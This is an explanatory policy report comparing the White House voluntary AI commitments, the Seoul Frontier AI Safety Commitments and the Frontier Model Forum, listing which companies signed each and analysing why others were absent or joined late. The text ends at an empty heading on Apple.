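# Which AI companies joined or declined voluntary safety pledges from 2023 to 2025

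## What did the three pledges ask, and who was on each list?

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public promises by AI companies to test their systems, secure them and tell the public about their risks. Developers could join three between 2023 and 2025. The White House commitments are eight promises that 16 companies accepted between July 2023 and July 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments (formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments) with 16 companies at an AI safety summit on 21 May 2024, and four more companies joined in February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and it has six members. Twenty-six companies appear on at least one of the three lists.

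### Why governments turned to promises

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI products reached the public faster than legislators could write rules for them. In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had accepted eight commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's text of the commitments, describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". By then it was preparing an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) and seeking a bipartisan law.

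The main attraction of the voluntary commitments was speed. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, any order, regulation or statute would take time to finish, and in the meantime the commitments offered some accountability and a possible model for later rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and make it easier to align expectations between countries with different legal systems.

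Outside groups accepted this reasoning only in part. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was blunter. Its *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) included a call for Congress and federal regulators to impose enforceable rules. Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments, so this stopgap outlasted the order.

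### The White House commitments

Of the eight promises, the first two fall under safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust. In plain words, the companies promised the following.

1. Test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with outside experts as well as their own staff. The tests look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattacks, at control over physical systems, at a model's capacity to copy itself and at social harms such as bias.
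2. Work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for that purpose.
3. Protect unreleased model weights. These are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it. Only staff who need the weights for their work should have access, and each company should have a programme for detecting threats from insiders.
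4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks or records of origin, together with tools that check whether a given item came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report with every significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses and the results of safety tests.
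7. Give priority to research on the risks that AI poses to society, including discrimination and the loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy advanced AI for large problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber defence, and support education about the technology.

An outsider could check some of these promises far more easily than others. It is clear whether a company offers a bounty for flaws in its AI systems, but it is hard to see what would break a general promise to "empower" a safety team, which is part of the seventh commitment. Because the White House had set no criteria for fulfilment, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. EPIC summarised the eighth promise as greater deployment of advanced AI systems. That hardly restrains the signers, who presumably intended to do it anyway.

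The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment refers to particular models, it covers only generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The White House's examples of models to surpass included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The testing and reporting promises therefore did not cover products that people were already using. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

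None of the eight White House commitments requires a company to withhold a model. The text opens with the principle that companies must make sure products are safe before releasing them, but it gives no measure of "safe". A company could find a dangerous capability in testing, describe it in a public report, release the model anyway, and still comply with the letter of the first and sixth commitments. The Seoul commitments went further on this point.

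### The Seoul commitments

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The follow-up in Seoul six months later produced more demanding promises and a wider group of signers. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized the presence of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

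The commitments apply only to frontier AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, defines this as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and whose capabilities equal or surpass those of the most advanced models. Each signer's main obligation to the public was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's rules for measuring severe risks, setting limits and acting when a model reaches them. Some signers had already begun this work. For example, OpenAI adopted what it called its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

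Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes", describe how a signer should manage its risks. Five of them fall under Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It considers foreseeable misuse, the strength of its safeguards and, where appropriate, the findings of independent evaluators and governments. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them and monitor how close its models come. Paragraph III covers ways to stay below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or tightening security around unreleased weights.

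Paragraph IV contains the promise that drew the most attention. A company must set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and it may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the previous four paragraphs.

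Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could guide someone without scientific training through producing a dangerous pathogen. It would test for that ability while training each new model. If a model came close, the company might train it to refuse such requests, add filters, and then test whether users could still extract the information. If the safeguards held, releasing the model would be consistent with the commitments. If they failed and nothing else worked, the company would be committed to neither releasing the model nor developing it further.

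Outcome 2, on accountability, consists only of paragraph VI, under which companies keep to the first five paragraphs and set up internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. Outcome 3 covers transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should share what they cannot publish with trusted bodies, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their compliance. The words "if at all" weaken the paragraph considerably, since a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

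Each signer sets the thresholds for its own promise to stop and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it should take advice from "trusted actors" on the thresholds. A company that sets its thresholds high enough may never have to stop anything. Signers may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Prize winner, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

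Published thresholds do, however, give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The Seoul text serves that purpose better than the White House one, because anyone can check whether a company has released a model past its own published limit, at least if the limit is precise and the test results are public.

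The Seoul signers, including companies from Seoul and Abu Dhabi that never dealt with the White House, also took on most of the earlier American promises. The preamble lists current good practices that they commit to implement, and the list follows the eight White House commitments item by item in shorter form, from red-teaming to using frontier AI for the world's great challenges.

### The Forum, and three meanings of "frontier"

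The Forum is a non-profit that its member companies fund through fees and oversee through a board. It develops shared safety practices, supports research and passes safety information between companies, governments and researchers. It admits members selectively.

The Frontier Model Forum is therefore different in kind from the two government lists, though it is connected to the first. The White House commitments included a promise to establish or join a forum on safety standards. The Forum's four founders all made that promise on 21 July 2023 and announced the Forum five days later. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint founding statement, does not present the Forum as fulfilling that promise, though it would.

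All three arrangements concern "frontier" models, but each defines them differently. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then released. The Seoul definition is looser because it also includes models that only match the best. The Frontier Model Forum first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, only the leading developer could have built. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines them as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it deliberately chose the wider definition to include more of those who could contribute.

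Under these definitions, a company whose models lag well behind the best can sign the Seoul commitments and, for now, have no model they apply to. It must still publish a safety framework, but its promise to stop would cover only models it might build later.

### The three lists

The table below groups the 26 companies by the government lists they appear on. The names in each of the three White House rounds come from Wang and colleagues, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) confirms that Apple signed on 26 July 2024. The first 16 Seoul names come from the UK government's announcement, and the four later ones come from MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the home countries of the first 16 Seoul signers. The Frontier Model Forum's dates come from its *Publications*.

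| Company | Home country and main business | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On both government lists** | | | | |
| Amazon | US, retail and cloud computing | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 20 May 2024 |
| Anthropic | US, AI developer | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 26 July 2023 (founder) |
| Cohere | Canada, language models for businesses | September 2023 | 21 May 2024 | – |
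| Google | US, search, cloud computing and AI | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 26 July 2023 (founder) |
| IBM | US, business computing | September 2023 | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Inflection AI | US, AI start-up | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Meta | US, social networks | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 20 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | US, software and cloud computing | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 26 July 2023 (founder) |
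| Nvidia | US, AI chips | September 2023 | 7 February 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | US, AI developer | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 26 July 2023 (founder) |
| **White House list only** | | | | |
| Adobe | US, design software | September 2023 | – | – |
| Apple | US, phones and computers | 26 July 2024 | – | – |
| Palantir | US, data-analysis software | September 2023 | – | – |
| Salesforce | US, business software | September 2023 | – | – |
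| Scale AI | US, training data for AI | September 2023 | – | – |
| Stability AI | UK, image generators | September 2023 | – | – |
| **Seoul list only** | | | | |
| 01.AI | China, open-source language models | – | 7 February 2025 | – |
| G42 | UAE, AI and cloud computing | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Magic | US, AI that writes code | – | 7 February 2025 | – |
| MiniMax | China, language models and chatbots | – | 7 February 2025 | – |
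| Mistral AI | France, language models | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Naver | South Korea, search and internet services | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea, electronics | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE, research institute | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| xAI | US, AI developer | – | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Zhipu | China, language models | – | 21 May 2024 | – |

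All seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 also signed in Seoul on the first day. The Forum's current members are those same companies without Inflection. Of the eight companies that joined the White House list in September 2023, only Cohere and IBM were among the first Seoul signers, and Nvidia signed the Seoul pledge nine months later. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum one day before the Seoul announcement.

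Almost all the companies on the White House list are American. The administration referred to its first 15 signers as U.S. companies, although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. Eight of the 20 Seoul signers come from outside North America, including three from China.

Many of the 26 companies do not build frontier models as their main business. Nvidia, for example, is chiefly a hardware company. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking firms with very different roles to make identical promises, including some that largely do not develop models and so have few model weights to protect. Salesforce's or Palantir's presence on a list therefore has a different significance from OpenAI's, and Adobe's absence from the Seoul list need not mean much.

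None of the three lists appears to have grown since February 2025. Apple was the last company to join the White House list. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the page for the Seoul text, showed one addition of signers, on 7 February 2025, and no later change as of June 2026. The Forum's news record, which runs into 2026, lists no new members after Amazon and Meta.

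### No penalties, no monitor, no way out

Neither government pledge carries a penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine found nothing about enforcement or compliance in the White House announcement, but saw an indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has in the past treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as one. It would have to show that a company broke a definite promise, and much of the White House text is too vague for that. The Seoul thresholds might give a regulator stronger grounds for a case if companies write them precisely.

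Neither pledge created a body to check on the signers. Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw of the White House commitments and recommend that signers of any future pledge report publicly, for instance after six months, on what they have done. The Seoul text requires transparency, but the companies supply the information and decide what is too sensitive to publish. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. When reporters asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

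The third gap, which has had less attention, is that neither text contains a procedure for leaving. There is no notice period, no duty to announce a withdrawal and no rule for a signer that changes owner or stops building models. The White House commitments end when equivalent regulation arrives, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. A company that quietly gave up on its promises would stay on the list, so the table above gives dates for joining but not for leaving.

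## Were the missing companies ever asked?

The public evidence does not show whether most of the companies missing from the two government lists were asked to join. The White House and the British and South Korean governments do not appear to have published the names of the companies they approached or their reasons for choosing them. The available evidence consists of a few remarks by officials to reporters, the attendance lists of two summits and one account of approaches to Chinese companies. It can explain some of the absences, but it does not establish that any company refused either pledge.

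### How the White House chose

The White House first chose companies for the meeting of chief executives on 4 May 2023. Arati Prabhakar, who directed its science and technology office, invited them, according to SFist's *Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman Summoned to White House* (2023). The invitation, which reporters obtained for Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023), named Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google and its parent Alphabet. The evening before the meeting, a senior official described them to reporters only as four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation", according to the White House's transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).

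Meta was the obvious omission. An administration official told CNN that the meeting concentrated on the companies then ahead in AI, particularly those with products for consumers, according to Mollman's (2023) Fortune article, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*. SC Magazine carried the same account, including the official's statement that Meta had not been invited. Both articles rely on the same unnamed official's comments to CNN, so they count as one piece of evidence, though it fits the invitation that Axios saw. The official's explanation was plausible because, although Meta was spending heavily on AI, its chief technology officer had just said that the company would not bring its generative AI to market until later in the year.

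Meta, Amazon and Inflection, which had all missed the May meeting, signed the first White House pledge eleven weeks later, in July. The White House does not seem to have explained how the group grew from four companies to seven. Meta's absence in May did not mean it would refuse to sign.

The day before the July announcement, reporters asked whether more companies would follow. NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* reports that an official would not confirm any but said that others had the same obligations and were welcome to join. One remark by an unnamed official is not enough to show that every absent company could have signed and chose not to. The White House does not appear to have set out any procedure for applying, and the next eight companies signed as a group at a meeting it had convened. Still, the remark gave companies that wanted to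 join some reason to contact the White House.

The choice of those eight is no better documented. *These tech giants are at the White House today* (Ordoñez, 2023) reported that their executives would meet the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff, but not why the administration had picked them. The White House named 20 governments it had consulted about the commitments but gave no equivalent account of the companies. No obvious rule connects the eight, either. They included Stability AI but not Midjourney, a rival maker of image generators, and Scale AI but not Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models.

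Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could use such agreements to their advantage while newcomers "don't have a say". That might explain why Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined, but it is less convincing for Anthropic and Inflection, which were both start-ups.

### The summits at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government published a list of the organisations that attended its summit at Bletchley Park. The list only partly shows who was invited, because it leaves out anyone who declined. Matt Clifford, a leading figure in planning the summit, said that it would have about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted focused talks, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The final list contained 40 "industry and related organisations". UKTN's *US firms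 dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 34 of them were technology companies and that half of the 40 had American headquarters. With so few places, a company could have missed Bletchley for reasons unrelated to its attitude to safety.

The UK government's attendance list for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), overlaps heavily with both pledges. It includes 14 of the 15 companies that had signed the White House pledge by then, all except Adobe, and 14 of the 16 that signed in Seoul the following May, all except G42 and Zhipu. Alibaba, Tencent, Hugging Face, the German developer Aleph Alpha and the American companies Adept and Databricks also attended but are on neither government list of signatories.

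*The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that the Seoul organisers followed the same invitation list as Bletchley. That may be true of governments, but it is hard to reconcile with the companies that attended. The UK government's list of Seoul participants has only 17 companies, and three of them (G42, LG AI Research and SK Telecom) had not been at Bletchley. LG AI Research and SK Telecom are South Korean, so the host government may have added them.

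Fourteen of the 17 companies at Seoul signed the commitments. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent did not. Zhipu and Inflection signed without being among the participants, so the organisers must have dealt with some companies outside the summit. A company's absence from the summit therefore does not prove that nobody approached it.

The UK government described the 16 signers as representing "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". It did not define "significant", and a list without Apple, Alibaba or Baidu would be hard to justify under most definitions.

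### Five kinds of absence

Given such thin records, it helps to separate the possible explanations for a missing name. There are five.

- Too new: the company did not exist when others signed, or its founders had only just announced it.
- Out of scope: the pledge covers a kind of model or business that the company does not have.
- Not asked: there is evidence that the organisers left the company out.
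- Refused: there is evidence that the organisers asked the company, or that it could have joined, and that it chose not to.
- Unknown: there is no good evidence either way.

A company can move from one group to another as it grows or as a pledge opens to new signers. It belongs in the "refused" group only if there is evidence that it declined, normally a statement from the company or the organisers. Other pledges have clear cases of this. In 2025 Meta publicly declined to sign the EU Code, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in September 2026 some companies attended a White House meeting on AI without signing the resulting accord. There seems to be no comparable evidence for the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul commitments.

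The table applies the sorting to eight companies that outsiders might expect to find on the lists. "Probably" marks an inference from circumstances.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Too new in July 2023, unknown afterwards | Signed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Too new for both 2023 rounds | Too new in May 2024, unknown afterwards |
| Midjourney | Unknown | Out of scope |
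| Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple | Signed | Unknown, probably not asked |
| Alibaba | Probably not asked | Unknown |
| Baidu | Probably not asked | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Probably not asked | Unknown |

Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, nine days before the first White House round. By then, the administration had been talking to the leading companies for more than two months. The July pledge applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, a focus that *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) singles out as notable. xAI had not released a model, so it had nothing to test or report on under the pledge.

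xAI's newness becomes a weaker explanation for its absence from the White House pledges as time passes. In September 2023 it was two months old and had no product, but it attended the Bletchley summit that November and signed the Seoul commitments the following May. Whether the White House ever approached it is unknown. The administration had left Musk out before. Mollman recalls that it did not invite Tesla to a meeting on electric vehicles in 2021. The press secretary explained that the companies present were the largest employers of unionised car workers. This precedent makes an oversight or a snub conceivable, but it is not evidence about xAI. A principled objection to voluntary promises is the least likely explanation, since xAI accepted the more demanding Seoul text within a year.

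Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, about four weeks after the Seoul summit, so it could not have signed in Seoul or in 2023. Four other companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, but Safe Superintelligence did not. It was eight months old by then, and it is unclear whether the British government had contacted it.

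The Seoul commitments cover only general-purpose models, so they would not have applied to Midjourney, which makes images. The White House commitments were more relevant to it. One was to help people recognise AI-generated images, and two other makers of image tools, Adobe and Stability AI, signed in September 2023. Outsiders cannot tell whether Midjourney declined to sign or the White House never asked it.

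The White House list included Scale AI, Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business was not building frontier models, so Hugging Face's focus on hosting other people's models does not explain its absence. Hugging Face was not among the participants in Seoul, but British officials, at least, knew the company because it had attended their summit at Bletchley. That contact makes it more likely that someone asked it to join a pledge at some point, but no account of such an invitation or of a reply appears to be public.

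Apple attended neither summit, and the British government seems to have dealt with industry largely through the summits. Apple is therefore missing from the Seoul list most likely because nobody asked it to sign. It signed the White House commitments two months later, which suggests it had no general aversion to such pledges. But Zhipu and Inflection signed the Seoul commitments without attending, so Apple could have been approached privately and declined.

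LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent are the companies most likely to have refused, because they attended the Seoul summit, or were at least on the guest list, and did not sign. They almost certainly knew about the pledge, but nobody has reported that the organisers asked them to sign it. They might also have wanted more time, and SK Telecom, a telephone operator, might have thought the pledge was meant for other companies.

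### Zhipu and the Chinese companies that did not sign

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 Seoul signers, though it was not the largest Chinese developer and took part in neither summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) ranks it third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses. The paper also gives the only available account of invitations to Chinese companies. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached some of these companies before the summit, after realising that an agreement without companies from the world's second AI power would be of limited use.

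This account shows that the organisers did not ignore China, but not whether they approached any particular company. Singer does not name the companies approached, or say how many there were or how they replied. He adds only that the low turnout was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. Alibaba had been at Bletchley, so the organisers had a contact at the company. Baidu and DeepSeek had been at neither summit. Before its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, DeepSeek was, in Singer's words, "a previously little-known Chinese AI start-up", so an organiser drawing up a list in early 2024 could easily have missed it.

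In December 2024 all three companies made similar promises at home, when seventeen Chinese firms signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signers, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek and ByteDance. Singer counts 16 of the 17 as new to such pledges, which leaves Zhipu as the only company on both the Chinese list and the original Seoul list.

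Singer compared the two texts and concluded that the Chinese drafters had probably drawn directly on the Seoul text, because the two are so similar and in places use identical wording. Both ask companies to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, set up internal structures for managing risk and apply frontier AI to global problems. In his view, China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea shortly before accepting the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. In 2023, for example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at Bletchley.

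The differences matter more to whether companies refused. The Chinese text goes further on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and it has a provision on open-source models, where Chinese companies are especially competitive. According to Singer, it lacks the Seoul text's emphasis on red lines, the thresholds for intolerable risk. He suggests that Beijing wanted to signal support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies, and may have seen red lines as too restrictive.

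On this evidence, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent were willing to make public promises about testing and transparency. Their signatures do not show whether they would have accepted thresholds and a promise to stop. The signatures are also weak evidence of the companies' own preferences, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely and a large firm might find it awkward to stay out. A company waiting for a signal from Beijing in May 2024 would likewise have been missing from the Seoul list regardless of what was in the pledge.

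Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. 01.AI and MiniMax did, but Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not. Their absence is more significant after that, because the two signings showed that the list was open to new signers, including Chinese ones, and the three had already accepted much of its content. Even so, nobody has shown that they were asked to sign.

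They stayed with the domestic pledge. Its sponsors issued an update at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and five more Chinese companies signed. The new version calls on companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cite reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results. A company can therefore carry out part of the Seoul commitments without signing them, though outsiders cannot check the work.

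### What an absence is worth as evidence

Whether an absence suggests refusal depends heavily on how likely the organisers were to have invited the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of invited companies refuse and that nobody joins without an invitation. If the organisers invited every company, all the absent companies refused, but if they invited only half, just one in six of the absent companies did.

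If 100 companies each had a 30% chance of being invited, the organisers would ask 30 of them on average. If 24 of those signed and 6 refused, 76 companies would be absent, made up of the 6 that refused and the 70 that were never asked. The probability that any one absent company had refused would be about 8%.

If the chance of an invitation rises to 95%, the organisers ask 95 companies, of which 76 sign and 19 refuse. The other 5 are never asked. The probability that an absent company refused is then 19 out of 24, or about 79%. The companies are as willing to sign as before, and only the chance of being invited has changed.

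In general, if *q* is the chance that the organisers asked a company and *r* is the chance that a company refuses when asked, the probability that an absent company refused is

*qr* / (1 − *q* + *qr*).

If 20% of invited companies refuse, an absent company is more likely to have refused than never to have been invited only when the chance of an invitation exceeds about 83%. If half refuse, the two probabilities in the example rise from 8% and 79% to about 18% and 90%. If only 5% refuse, they fall to about 2% and 49%, so even near-universal invitations would not settle whether an absent company had refused.

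No one knows the true refusal rate, but the Seoul lists allow a rough guess. If the organisers asked only the 17 companies that took part, plus Zhipu and Inflection, then 3 of 19 did not sign, or about 16%. This estimate may be too low, because Singer's account implies that the organisers may have invited other Chinese firms, and any that did not sign would raise the rate.

Tencent took part in both summits, so it is closer to the case with a 95% chance of an invitation, and it is reasonable to suspect it chose not to sign. Baidu took part in neither, so the lower figure is the better starting point for May 2024, although the approaches made to Chinese companies raise it by an unknown amount. For Hugging Face and the White House list, there is no good basis for any figure.

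The calculation also depends on a clear distinction between companies that were asked and companies that were not, which rarely exists in real negotiations. Officials often sound out a company before formally inviting it. If the company seems uninterested, they may never send the invitation, and it will look as if the company was never asked. Both sides have reason to keep the exchange quiet, because the company would not want to seem careless about safety and the government would not want to announce a pledge alongside the names of those who declined.

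## Why did some companies join late?

Twelve companies joined at least one of the government lists after its first announcement. Eight, including Nvidia, signed the White House commitments on 12 September 2023, and Apple signed on 26 July 2024. The British government added Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its founding, but the Forum selects its members, so the timing may reflect its decision as much as theirs.

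A company might join late because a new product brings it within a pledge's scope, because a summit or anniversary offers publicity, or because it has seen that earlier signers faced little enforcement. Companies rarely explain their timing, so most of the evidence is circumstantial.

### A wider scope for the September signers

Eight companies signed in September 2023, less than eight weeks after the first seven, but they signed a different text. Under the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a new model only had to beat the signer's own best model, not the industry's, to be covered.

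Five of the eight promises depend on this threshold: red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content and publishing reports on new models. The other three, on sharing information, studying risks to society and applying AI to large problems, have no such limit.

Under the July scope, a company far behind the leaders could have signed and then released models without testing or reporting on any of them, because none would have beaten GPT-4. The September scope covered the company's next flagship model.

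Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on an invented scale of overall power, and a company's own best scores 40. After signing, the company releases three models that score 50, 45 and 60, in that order. The table shows which of them the five promises would cover. The September column has two versions because the signer's "current" best model, as the text puts it, could mean its best when it signed or its best at each release.

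| Model released | July scope | September scope, threshold fixed at signing | September scope, threshold rising with each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, scoring 50 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Second, scoring 45 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Third, scoring 60 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The July text has the same ambiguity. If its threshold stayed at its July 2023 level, a slower company would have come into scope when it passed GPT-4. If the threshold rose with the industry, a company that never took the lead would never have had a model in scope.

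The change made the September signatures more meaningful. Under the July text, a developer such as Cohere would have been making promises about models it might never build, while the September text applied to the next major model it released. The change probably mattered less to Stability AI and Adobe, which make image generators, because the White House's example of the frontier for images was DALL-E 2, a 2022 OpenAI model that was much easier to surpass than GPT-4.

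It also produced an odd difference between early and late signers. Meta and Inflection signed in July, although the White House named none of their models as examples of the frontier. As written, the pledges therefore committed Cohere, which signed later, to test and report on more of its future models than Meta. No announcement shows that the first seven companies ever adopted the wider scope.

Other changes made the September text easier to accept. A new sentence in the introduction states that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. Signers must still consider weapons, cyberattacks and the other listed dangers when they test a model, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The maker of an image generator could therefore reasonably skip tests of whether its model can break into computer networks. Red-teaming and information sharing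 must also be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts. This condition makes sense for a company such as Salesforce, which handles other firms' data, but it also gives signers a reason not to share information about incidents.

The White House did not mention the new scope when it announced the September round. Officials may have noticed that the July scope would have made most of the new signatures meaningless, and they may have accepted softer wording in exchange for changing it. Both suggestions are guesses based on the text, since no account of the negotiations appears to be public.

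### What the September signers had to gain

None of the eight companies seems to have explained why it signed in September rather than July. The simplest explanation is that the White House brought them together as a group in September, but it is unknown whether it had approached any of them earlier. Public statements from four of the companies suggest why the pledge appealed to them.

Adobe was already doing work that matched the promise to help people recognise AI-generated content. In a case study for the *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024) of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on AI, Adobe wrote that since 2022 it had automatically attached Content Credentials, a record of where an image came from, to every image customers downloaded from Adobe Stock. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios in *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023)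 that "we need that momentum from the White House" to push such initiatives forward. Adobe was also urging the other signers to back the FAIR Act, a proposed law to protect people's rights over digital copies of themselves.

Scale AI had a more direct commercial interest, because companies that promised to test their models were potential customers. Its *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) argued that signers could keep the commitments only with robust testing of their models. Scale AI had built a platform for such testing, and it had provided the one used at that summer's DEF CON hacker convention for what it called the largest red-teaming exercise to date.

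Nvidia signed its pledge on the same Tuesday that its chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified about AI legislation to a Senate subcommittee, and a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due at a closed meeting with senators. *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, a post by Finkle on the company's blog, presented all three events together. Dally told the senators that regulators had a natural role in making sure that exceptionally large new models were safe, but urged them to keep AI tools widely available. Evidence that Nvidia took safety seriously had an obvious use in making that case.

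Palantir's statement had a similar purpose. Akash Jain, who ran its American government business, praised discussions that led to "safeguards without stopping AI development", according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. He was at the White House meeting that day.

Publicity and access to officials therefore explain this round better than new products do. None of the four companies linked its signature to a launch, and for developers behind the frontier, the scope of the pledge had changed. The White House was drafting its executive order and senators were considering laws, so companies had reasons to appear cooperative. But these events may explain the date of the announcement and not the decisions to sign, because the companies may have agreed weeks earlier and waited for the White House to pick a day.

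### Apple after Apple Intelligence

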